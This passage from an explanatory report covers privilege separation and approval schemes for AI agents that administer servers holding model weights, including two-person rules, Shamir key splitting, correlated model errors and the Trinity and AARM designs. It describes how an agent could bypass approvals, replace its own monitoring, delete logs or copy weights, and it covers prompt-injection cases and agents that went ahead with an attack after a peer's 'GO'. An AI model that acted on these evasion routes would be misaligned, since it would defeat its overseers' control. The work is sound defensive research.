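With a physical key required, a stolen password isn't enough to gain access. The colleague can judge the employee's justification, and investigators can compare it with what the employee did. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this kind of rule a "prescript", which discourages abuse by making somebody consider whether the access is needed.

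The time limit helps against stolen accounts. Suppose an engineer needs the weights for four hours a month. If he has standing access, a thief with his account can reach the weights at any time. If his access is temporary, a thief who arrives at a random time has about a 1 in 180 chance of finding it active. Otherwise the thief has to wait or submit a request that a colleague will read.

The system is weaker against a hostile engineer. Someone who maintains the model servers has legitimate reasons to request access every week, and the colleague who approves the request doesn't necessarily see what the engineer does in the next four hours. The benefit Anthropic describes is that a compromise of any one account is less likely to expose the weights. This is consistent with the ASL-3 standard, which excludes employees who can request access. To stop such an employee, a second person would have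 to approve individual actions, such as each copy of a weights file, which would take far more of everyone's time.

Exceptions also weaken the two-person rule. If an emergency procedure lets one engineer skip the approval, anyone who can declare an emergency can act alone. Anthropic's plans for further work include "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

### What a second approval is worth

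Suppose a company has n administrators and each is independently hostile with probability p. Under a one-person rule, any hostile administrator can do the damage alone, so the rule fails unless all n are honest:

P₁ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Under a two-person rule, a single hostile administrator isn't enough. Assume for now that any two hostile administrators will cooperate and that an honest one always refuses a harmful request. The rule then fails only if at least two are hostile, so the formula also subtracts the probability that exactly one is:

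P₂ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The table uses an invented value of 1% for p.

| Administrators | One-person rule fails | Two-person rule fails | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 22 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% | 4.4 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 59.5% | 1.5 |

The second approval helps least in the largest group, because that group probably contains two hostile people. The two-person rule therefore works best together with least privilege. With 50 administrators, the rule alone reduces the risk from 39.5% to 8.9%, and also cutting the group to 10 reduces it to 0.4%.

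The assumption that any two hostile administrators will cooperate is pessimistic. They have to find each other first, and each risks approaching an honest colleague who reports the conversation. The company can make collusion harder by having the system choose the approver at random. If two of the 50 administrators are hostile, a request from one has a 1 in 49 chance of reaching the other.

The assumption that honest colleagues always refuse is optimistic. Let d be the chance that a lone hostile administrator gets an honest colleague to approve a harmful request. The probability of failure becomes:

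P₂ + d(P₁ − P₂)

For 50 administrators, this is 8.9% if d is zero, about 24% if d is one half, and 39.5% if colleagues approve everything, which is the same as with no second approval. Good evidence about d is scarce, and the 93% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't establish its value. Repeated attempts also increase d. A 10% chance of success per attempt becomes 41% after five, unless a refusal alerts somebody.

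### Fifty copies of one model

The formulas also assume that whether one administrator is hostile is independent of whether another is. Suppose instead that all 50 administrators are copies of one AI model, with a 1% chance that all are hostile and a 99% chance that all are harmless. Both rules then fail with probability 1%. If one copy is hostile, every colleague it could ask for approval is hostile too, so requiring a second or third approval doesn't reduce the risk.

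Comparing the 1% risk with the 39.5% for 50 people under a one-person rule is misleading. The 1% is lower because the company takes that chance once instead of 50 times, but the average number of hostile administrators is one half in both cases. The most likely bad outcome with people is one hostile administrator among 49 honest ones, who may notice the damage and repair it, whereas if the copies are hostile, all 50 are hostile at once. There is also no good reason to give a model the same 1% as a person, since nobody has measured either number.

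Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Copies of a model share their training, so they may share a dangerous goal or a gap in their knowledge. Even copies of a harmless model can fail together if each reads a document containing the same malicious instruction. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If Claude also wrote one of those changes, the author and one of the reviewers would have the same blind spots.

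Two people can also fail for a common reason, such as an executive who gives orders to both the requester and the approver, or a login system that controls both accounts. Even an unlikely common cause can outweigh the independent risks. With 10 human administrators, the two-person rule fails 0.4% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance that a flaw in the approval software lets anyone bypass the rule, the total rises to 1.4%. Requiring a third person only lowers it to about 1.01%, so the company would do better to fix the software.

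Assuming that either all copies of a model are hostile or none are is extreme. OpenAI's agents ran on only two models during the attack on Hugging Face but made different choices, so requiring a second agent's approval might have prevented some of the harm. This requirement could also have made things worse, since one hesitant agent went ahead after another gave it a "GO".

### Splitting a decryption key

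If software enforces the two-person rule, whoever administers that software may be able to switch the rule off. A company can avoid this for encrypted weights by splitting the decryption key so that no single holder has enough information to decrypt them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979.

To split a key among three people so that any two can recover it, the company hides the key in the equation of a straight line. Two points determine a line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. The method uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Take 7 as the key, 3 as a randomly chosen slope and 11 as the prime:

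f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The three shares are 10, 2 and 5, the remainders when f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16 are divided by 11. The security team gets the first share, the machine-learning team the second and an outside auditor the third. Each holder also knows the value of x for their share.

Suppose the security team and the machine-learning team want to decrypt the weights. From x = 1 to x = 2, the value changes from 10 to 2, so the slope is −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. The machine-learning team and the auditor find the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and stepping back from x = 2 to x = 0 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. The security team and the auditor see a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they also get a slope of 3 and a key of 7.

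One share alone reveals nothing about the key. The security team knows only that the key plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. The key could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 1 with a slope of 9, and each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope. If the company instead cut the key in half, each holder would know half of its digits. Real systems replace 11 with a prime so large that nobody could try every key.

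Giving out a third share, while still requiring only two to rebuild the key, protects against loss. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing a share, a key that needs both of two shares becomes unrecoverable 9.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a key that needs any two of three. However, a third share also creates more pairs of holders who could collude. If each share instead has a 5% chance of being controlled by an attacker, the chance that the attacker can rebuild the key rises from 0.25% to 0.7%.

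Splitting the key protects it only while the shares are apart, and whoever generated the key could have kept a copy. To use the key, the holders must combine their shares on some machine. That machine's administrator may be able to read the combined key unless the hardware prevents it, as in designs that release keys only to attested machines. Once the weights are decrypted, anyone who can copy them no longer needs the key. If three copies of one model held the shares, they would effectively be a single holder.

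### How often different models make the same mistakes

A company could try to avoid common causes of failure by having one developer's model review requests from another developer's model. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same errors, which is relevant to honest mistakes and to requests that deceive a reviewer. They have not measured whether different models would be hostile at the same time, and models that make the same errors may have different goals.

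Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

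Having the same developer was associated with 2 to 7 percentage points more agreement, so changing supplier removes only a small part of the problem. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. A company that picks the two best models may therefore get two with similar weaknesses.

The value of a two-party rule depends largely on how often the second reviewer misses what the first one missed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models were wrong about 32% of the time on average, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Based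 on these averages, when one model was wrong, a second was also wrong an estimated 59% of the time, compared with 32% if their errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For k judges with an average correlation of φ:

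effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. Two models with the same correlation are equivalent to about 1.4, so the second reviewer adds less than half of what an independent one would.

The same correlation increases the rate of shared misses by a larger factor when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each miss 1% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both miss the same request 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, both miss it about 0.4% of the time, or 40 times as often. Nobody knows whether a correlation from a reading test would hold for rare security errors, so this example shows only how sensitive the result is to correlation.

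The correlation also varies between groups of models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different providers. Using a different kind of automated reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, which persisted when the researchers tried each vendor's higher tier.

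Some of these shared errors may be faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an analysis of 37 models, found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same answer and the answer key disagreed. It attributes this to a flawed test. Kohli's sample deliberately includes sentences that people disagree about, so a model's "error" sometimes matches the answer of a human minority. But item difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

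Most of this research combines the models' answers by majority vote, which makes poor use of a second opinion when errors are correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Under a two-party rule, a single refusal stops the action, so the rule can benefit from one dissenting model that a majority vote would overrule.

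This benefit comes with many false alarms. Suppose nine models reviewed access requests with the same pattern of errors as in Kohli's test, and any one of them could block a request. Only about 5% of harmful requests would get through, compared with 32% for a typical single model. But all nine models were right on only 290 of the 1,000 items, so they would also block about 71% of legitimate requests. Somebody would have to decide which blocked requests to release, and the company would depend on that person's judgement.

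## Separating privileges when an AI agent is one of the administrators

Human approval of an agent's requests can protect the company only if the agent can't bypass it. In the configuration-repository example, the overnight agent can bypass it easily by editing a file. The deployment program applies the file, and a few steps later the agent can decrypt the model weights without anyone's approval. The company therefore has to divide the powers of the agent's account before approvals can do much good.

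### Powers to keep apart

An agent shouldn't be able to both propose a change and approve it. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to an agent that submits share trades. A trade that breaks the fund's limits needs approval from someone who holds the right role and isn't the submitter. Software can enforce this separation by comparing the submitter's and approver's account names, but only if the agent has its own account. An agent that can also use an engineer's login could submit a trade under one name and approve it under the other.

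An AI agent also shouldn't control the logs of its own actions, because if it can delete entries, it can hide both mistakes and deliberate misconduct. NIST Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, recommends a similar separation for people, in which staff who administer access control don't also administer audit functions.

Using a permission is different from granting it, and an agent that restarts servers doesn't need to decide who else may restart them. Podala Narasimha excludes four permissions from the roles he gives agents on Kubernetes: reading secrets, issuing account tokens, running commands inside other containers and editing access rules. An agent could use any of these directly to gain more access, although only the last looks like a power to grant permissions.

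An agent that runs on a model server shouldn't be able to replace that server's software. The software may record what the model reads and writes, and may filter its outputs, so an agent that can replace it can switch off its own monitoring or load different weights in place of its own. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice to hold this privilege, for the same reasons that copies are poor approvers of each other's requests.

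Yu and colleagues point out that a logical separation becomes a security boundary only when the credentials, privileges and failure domains are separate too. Drawing four separate boxes on a diagram is therefore not enough. If the log server and the model server accept the same administrator password, anyone who has it can control both.

### Which routes each split closes

The table applies each split on its own to the repository example.

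| Split | What the company changes | Route it closes | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing and approving | A person must accept each edit before the deployment program sees it | From the agent to the repository, and so to everything beyond it | Mislead the approver, or send so many edits that nobody reads them properly |
| Acting and recording | The security team controls log retention and the log server | From the repository to old log entries | Stop new entries from arriving, if it controls the program that sends them |
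| Using and granting | Roles and key policies move to a second repository | From the repository to the agent's own limits and the key service | Replace the model server's software and copy the weights from memory |
| Running on a server and replacing its software | A release team signs the software, and servers reject anything unsigned | From the repository to the model server's software | Give itself a stronger role and rewrite the key policy |

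The last two rows show why the company needs both splits to protect the weights. If it only moves the key policy out of the agent's reach, the agent can still copy the weights from a running server's memory. Requiring signed software prevents that copying, but on its own it still lets the agent get the weights through the key policy.

The company also needs two deployment programs. If it moves the role definitions to a second repository but keeps one program with full rights to deploy from both, the agent can write a new role definition into the repository it still controls, and the program will apply it. The program that deploys from the agent's repository should only be able to change the settings the agent is meant to change.

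With all four splits in place, the agent can still adjust memory limits, restart servers and install updates that the release team has signed. It can cause an outage with any of these. But by the reachability test, it is no longer part of the trusted computing base for the weights' confidentiality, provided the graph has no missing arrows.

In the table, approval closes every route at once, but it works only while the approver refuses bad changes. The other splits hold even when nobody is reviewing changes. A company that can't implement every split should probably start by moving roles, logs and server software out of the agent's repository, then require approval for the risky changes that remain.

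### Trinity: a planner that cannot act

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory describe a design called Trinity, which divides the agent into a planner and a worker with a gate between them. The planner reads documents, web pages and messages, any of which may contain hidden instructions, but has no permission to carry out privileged actions. The worker has those permissions but never reads the raw documents. The gate is an ordinary program with no language model in it.

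The planner picks an action from a fixed list and fills in its parameters. The gate then applies a function σ:

σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

The context includes who is asking and how sensitive the data is. If the decision is "allow", a small adapter turns the action into a command and the worker runs it. The planner never writes the command itself. For the overnight agent, the list might contain "set memory limit", "restart server" and "propose edit". Because that list has no action for changing a role, even a planner that an attacker fully controls couldn't request a role change.

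Trinity also labels data, for example as untrusted, internal or confidential, and blocks transfers to less trusted destinations unless a separate, logged step permits them. In one example from the paper, a PDF contains hidden instructions to email out a private login key. The planner proposes the email, and the gate blocks it because the key came from a confidential source.

Another sample rule requires the user's confirmation before the gate opens confidential data if the agent's most recent input was untrusted. Because the rule checks only the most recent input, an attacker could get past it if a trusted message arrived after the malicious one. The rule on emails would still stop the key from leaving, but a company whose policies had only the weaker rule would lack that protection.

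Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the gate is correct and every privileged action passes through it, no model output can make a denied action happen. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the hard part is meeting the conditions. The company has to trust the gate's parser and policy engine, the labelling, the adapters and the log. It also has to trust whoever writes the policies, identified in the paper only as "humans". In the overnight example, the gate would have to run somewhere the agent doesn't administer, or the agent could replace it.

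The paper proposes targets but reports no tests. The targets include no forbidden actions on benchmarks of hidden instructions, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, less than a 10% drop in completed tasks and a median delay below 50 milliseconds. At a 5% error rate, about five of every 100 legitimate requests an agent made overnight would be refused, and someone would have to resolve them in the morning.

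### AARM: a check before each action

Errico's AARM leaves the agent undivided and puts a check between it and its tools. The system intercepts each action, adds it to the session history, checks both against the company's policy, and decides how to handle the action. It then writes a signed receipt recording the action, the identities involved, the decision and any human approver. The receipts separate acting from recording as long as the agent can't access the signing key or the company's receipt storage.

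The system can allow an action, deny it, change its parameters, send it to a person, or defer it until more information arrives. As an example of when to defer, Errico describes an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window, which might be sensible or might be an attack. If nothing resolves the doubt within a time limit, the system denies the action.

An agent's earlier actions matter because two actions that are harmless separately can together cause a leak. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to email a business partner, but if it does the first and then the second, it could send the records out of the company. AARM can deny the email because of what the agent read earlier.

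Errico also suggests measuring how far an agent has drifted from its original request. A separate model converts the request and the proposed action into lists of numbers, and the system calculates:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Two texts with nearly the same meaning should score near zero. If an engineer asked for tonight's updates, restarting a server should score lower than rewriting the key policy. No threshold suits every company, so each would have to calibrate its own. The score also comes from a learned model, which an attacker might fool with careful wording. Some actions are forbidden whatever their score. Errico's list of these includes disabling security controls, which could cover cutting the audit log's retention from 90 days to one.

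If an agent maintains its own servers, where the company puts the check affects how easily the agent can bypass it. A library inside the agent's program has the most context, but an agent that can replace the program can remove the library. A gateway on the network is harder to avoid, but it doesn't cover direct database connections or commands the agent runs locally. A monitor in the operating system's kernel is the hardest to bypass, but it records only low-level operations, such as opening a file, which aren't enough to show whether the agent is doing what the user requested. If an outside vendor runs the software, the vendor has to provide a hook for the check, and the customer has to trust the vendor to use it every time.

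Errico recommends combining these, with the kernel monitor as a backstop. In the overnight example, the backstop would work only if the agent also lacked unrestricted control of the machine that hosts the monitor. Anyone who can edit the policy store can still turn a denial into permission, wherever the check runs. The specification includes test procedures for implementers but reports no measurements of its own.

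### Several layers on Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's framework comes closest to the case of the overnight agent. He illustrates it with an alert about errors in a payment service. A "reader" agent with read-only tools summarises the logs. A planner receives the summary and proposes restarting the service. Because the service is in production, a gateway holds the request until an engineer approves it. A separate tool server then performs the restart, and the Kubernetes API server checks the request again before it takes effect.

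The agents have no network route to the API server, so they can't skip the gateway. The engineer's approval expires and contains a fingerprint of the exact tool and arguments, so an agent can't get approval to restart one service and use it to restart another.

For lasting changes, the agent's tool can only open a pull request, a proposed edit to the repository that somebody else must accept. This separates proposing from approving, as in the repository example. The agent can propose freely because a person reviews the result. Direct changes in production need approval each time, and deletions there are forbidden. The platform team owns the settings that link Kubernetes accounts to cloud permissions, so an agent with write access to its own part of the cluster can't use that access to widen those permissions.

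Both the gateway and the API server should refuse to reduce a service to zero running copies. But the sample rule for the API server applies only to accounts in the agents' section of the cluster. In the reference design, requests reach the API server from the tool servers, whose accounts are in another section, so the rule doesn't apply to them. The accompanying text says the rules should cover accounts in both sections, but a team that copied the sample unchanged would have only the gateway's check and might not notice until that check failed.

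Podala Narasimha calls the samples illustrative and lists inconsistent policies among the remaining risks. He analyzes four attacks but runs none of them. Whichever rules a company adopts, it still has to trust the platform team that can change them.

### A small test of approval

Ullah and Ahmed did test a split between recommending, approving and acting, although on a much smaller system. In RuralShield, a language model recommends a response to a security alert, and fixed code decides whether that response needs a person's approval. The person has 15 minutes to answer. A separate program checks the approval and the target again before changing anything. In nine runs on AWS, two approved actions switched off a test function, and the system later restored it both times. Nothing changed when the person refused or didn't answer in time.

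The approval page accepts anyone who has the signed link from the email. That may be adequate for a small trial, but an agent that administered the mail server could read the link and approve its own request. A company would also need to prevent the agent from accessing the approver's inbox, login and device.

The model's behaviour was less reassuring. For an ordinary threat to the test function, it recommended only telling a person. When the alert also contained an attacker's instructions, it recommended shutting the function down, and the human operator approved. The same pattern appeared in a pair of cases run outside AWS, up to the request for approval. Each case had only one response, so the difference could be chance, and the operator was testing the workflow, not judging a real emergency. Still, the trial shows that a malicious instruction can pass through a properly enforced approval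 process if the operator approves the request.

### Approvers who tire or cannot judge

Errico writes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute. At 200 a minute, a person who had to approve every call would have 0.3 seconds for each. Errico leaves approval fatigue as an open problem and suggests approving similar actions in batches or requiring approval only for risky ones.

Asking for human approval less often is more promising than batching requests. Suppose an agent working overnight makes 60 changes and each takes five minutes to review carefully, or five hours in total. If 55 of them only adjust memory within a safe range, the company can allow those automatically and spend 25 minutes reviewing the other five. Batching also saves time, but reviewers can more easily miss a bad change among twenty good ones.

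Even a well-rested approver can't properly judge a request they don't understand. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Because the work required people with US security clearances, "digital escorts" in the United States entered the engineers' commands for them. Many escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers, and some were former military personnel with little coding experience. A former Microsoft engineer told ProPublica that an escort wouldn't know if a script with an innocent name did something malicious.

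Microsoft said that its arrangements complied with US government requirements, that the engineers abroad had no direct access to customer systems or data, and that the escorts were cleared and trained. It also described an internal review of requests. Days after the article appeared, the company announced that engineering teams in China would no longer provide technical assistance for the department's cloud services. This removed the engineers who had caused the most concern but did not improve the escorts' ability to understand commands.

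ProPublica reported a risk of sabotage or spying but didn't establish that either had happened. The escort arrangement it described is still the closest human parallel to an engineer approving the work of an agent that writes code faster and perhaps better than he does. The escorts technically controlled every command, so an audit that checked only whether a cleared American had entered each one would have found nothing wrong.

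A company can make requests easier to judge by showing approvers the exact arguments, a preview of what would change, and the agent's reasons, as Podala Narasimha does. Trinity's fixed list also helps, because "set memory limit to 8 gigabytes" takes less skill to assess than a 200-line script. Some changes to a model server will always need an expert to judge them, and in those cases the company should find one or refuse the request.

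The company can also test its approvers by occasionally planting requests that look harmful but do nothing if approved. If approvers reject 20 out of 20 planted requests, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 rejections without a miss to bring that limit down to 1%.

### What separation costs

Automatic checks add little delay, whereas waiting for a person can take 15 minutes or all night. Bhattarai and Vu's target is 50 milliseconds, compared with the six or seven seconds that the model in RuralShield usually took to assess an alert. Errico expects simple rules to take less than a millisecond, although measuring drift might take tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

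The number of messages is a poor measure of this overhead. Yu and colleagues' agent needed 27 messages, counting requests and replies separately, to answer one question about the carbon intensity of four shareholdings. Eight of those were for calculating the four companies' figures. Answering the question only required reading data, so it triggered neither the policy check on trades nor the approval step. Their other questions took 5 to 41 messages. A trade within the fund's limits took 31 to 33, and one that broke them took 33 before the system held it for approval. That approval would mainly add the time spent waiting for somebody to answer.

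Requiring an engineer's approval undermines part of the reason for having the overnight agent. The company wanted maintenance to happen while its engineers slept, but a request at 3 a.m. either wakes one of them or waits until morning. Waiting is usually fine for a change to the audit log but worse for an urgent security update, since attackers can exploit the unpatched flaw in the meantime. A company could let the agent install updates that the release team has already signed and queue everything else for approval.

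The structural splits cost more to set up because they need a second repository, another deployment program and somebody to maintain the rules. But these costs don't grow with every action the agent takes, so a small company may find them easier to afford than a qualified approver every night.

### Emergencies

Companies most want to skip the second approval in an emergency, which is also when mistakes are most likely. NIST's catalogue advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

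One way to reduce the conflict is to set different rules for actions that take power away from the agent and actions that give it more. Podala Narasimha calls for a rehearsed kill switch that revokes the agent's credentials, stops it and cuts off its network access. One person should be able to use it, because a false alarm means some lost work but doesn't expose the weights. Giving the agent a stronger role can wait until two people approve it, even during an outage.

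The company can also approve some repairs in advance. Two engineers might agree that the agent may always restart a failed server or return it to the last approved version of its software. The agent can then do either at night without asking. Somebody has to keep the list of approved versions up to date, since returning to an old one may bring back a security flaw.

Errico forbids AARM systems from letting actions through when the check on them isn't working. Without that rule, an agent could get around the check by overloading it, even unintentionally. But the rule also lets a broken check stop all of the agent's work, so people need another way in. An emergency account can provide one if the company stores its credentials outside the systems the agent maintains, sends an alert whenever somebody uses it, and reviews what they did. The agent should not be able to declare the emergency that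 unlocks the account.

### A second AI as the approver

A second AI model could review requests continuously, but Bhattarai and Vu argue that it can't provide a guarantee. If a model decides what counts as an instruction by looking only at the text, an attacker could write some text that has a nonzero chance of fooling it. This also applies to a "guardian" model that reads the same material as the agent.

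The result is weaker than it sounds, because a probability above zero could still be extremely small, and people who judge requests from text on a screen can be fooled too. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval dialogs, so that the person saw one action and approved another. The argument is still a good reason to use a fixed rule instead of a second model where possible.

A second model is safer with a veto than with the power to approve. Let G be the set of requests that pass the company's fixed rules and any human approval, and V the set that the second model doesn't block. The company carries out only the requests in both:

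carried out = G ∩ V

This set can never be larger than G. A confused or hostile reviewer can block useful work, but it can't let through anything the company would otherwise have refused. If the model's approval replaces the human's, this protection disappears, and any weaknesses the two models share matter much more.

The company also has to decide what the reviewer reads. If the reviewer sees only the proposed action and its arguments, a malicious instruction in a document is less likely to reach both models. But the reviewer may then be unable to tell whether the action makes sense, because the reason for it was in the document. The reviewer needs no administrative permissions in either case, and giving it any would create another powerful account to protect.

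### Official guidance

The most specific official text on two-person approval is in NIST's catalogue, which predates today's AI agents. Under "dual authorization", two authorised individuals must approve a privileged command. The catalogue suggests rotating this duty among staff to make collusion harder, and an optional control applies the same rule to moving or deleting audit records. Each organisation chooses which commands to cover. The catalogue doesn't address whether an AI agent could be one of the two individuals, but counting an agent that had also made the request would defeat the purpose.

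In May 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from four other countries released guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026) lists privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks. The agencies want humans to keep approving high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they also recommend strong divisions of labour to stop one failure from spreading.

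The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarises the advice more restrictively, telling organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Maintaining production servers with a platform engineer's account is hard to describe as low-risk, so a company that took this literally wouldn't deploy the overnight agent in its original form. The company would have a better case for deploying it with the four splits in place, although the agent could still cause an outage. In an August incident notice, the Directorate (2026) again recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

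NIST is also working on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. In the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to adapt existing identity systems to agents. They ask industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses (Identiverse, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page offers a summary of the responses and lists the project as still soliciting comments, so companies that already give agents administrator accounts are setting their own limits.
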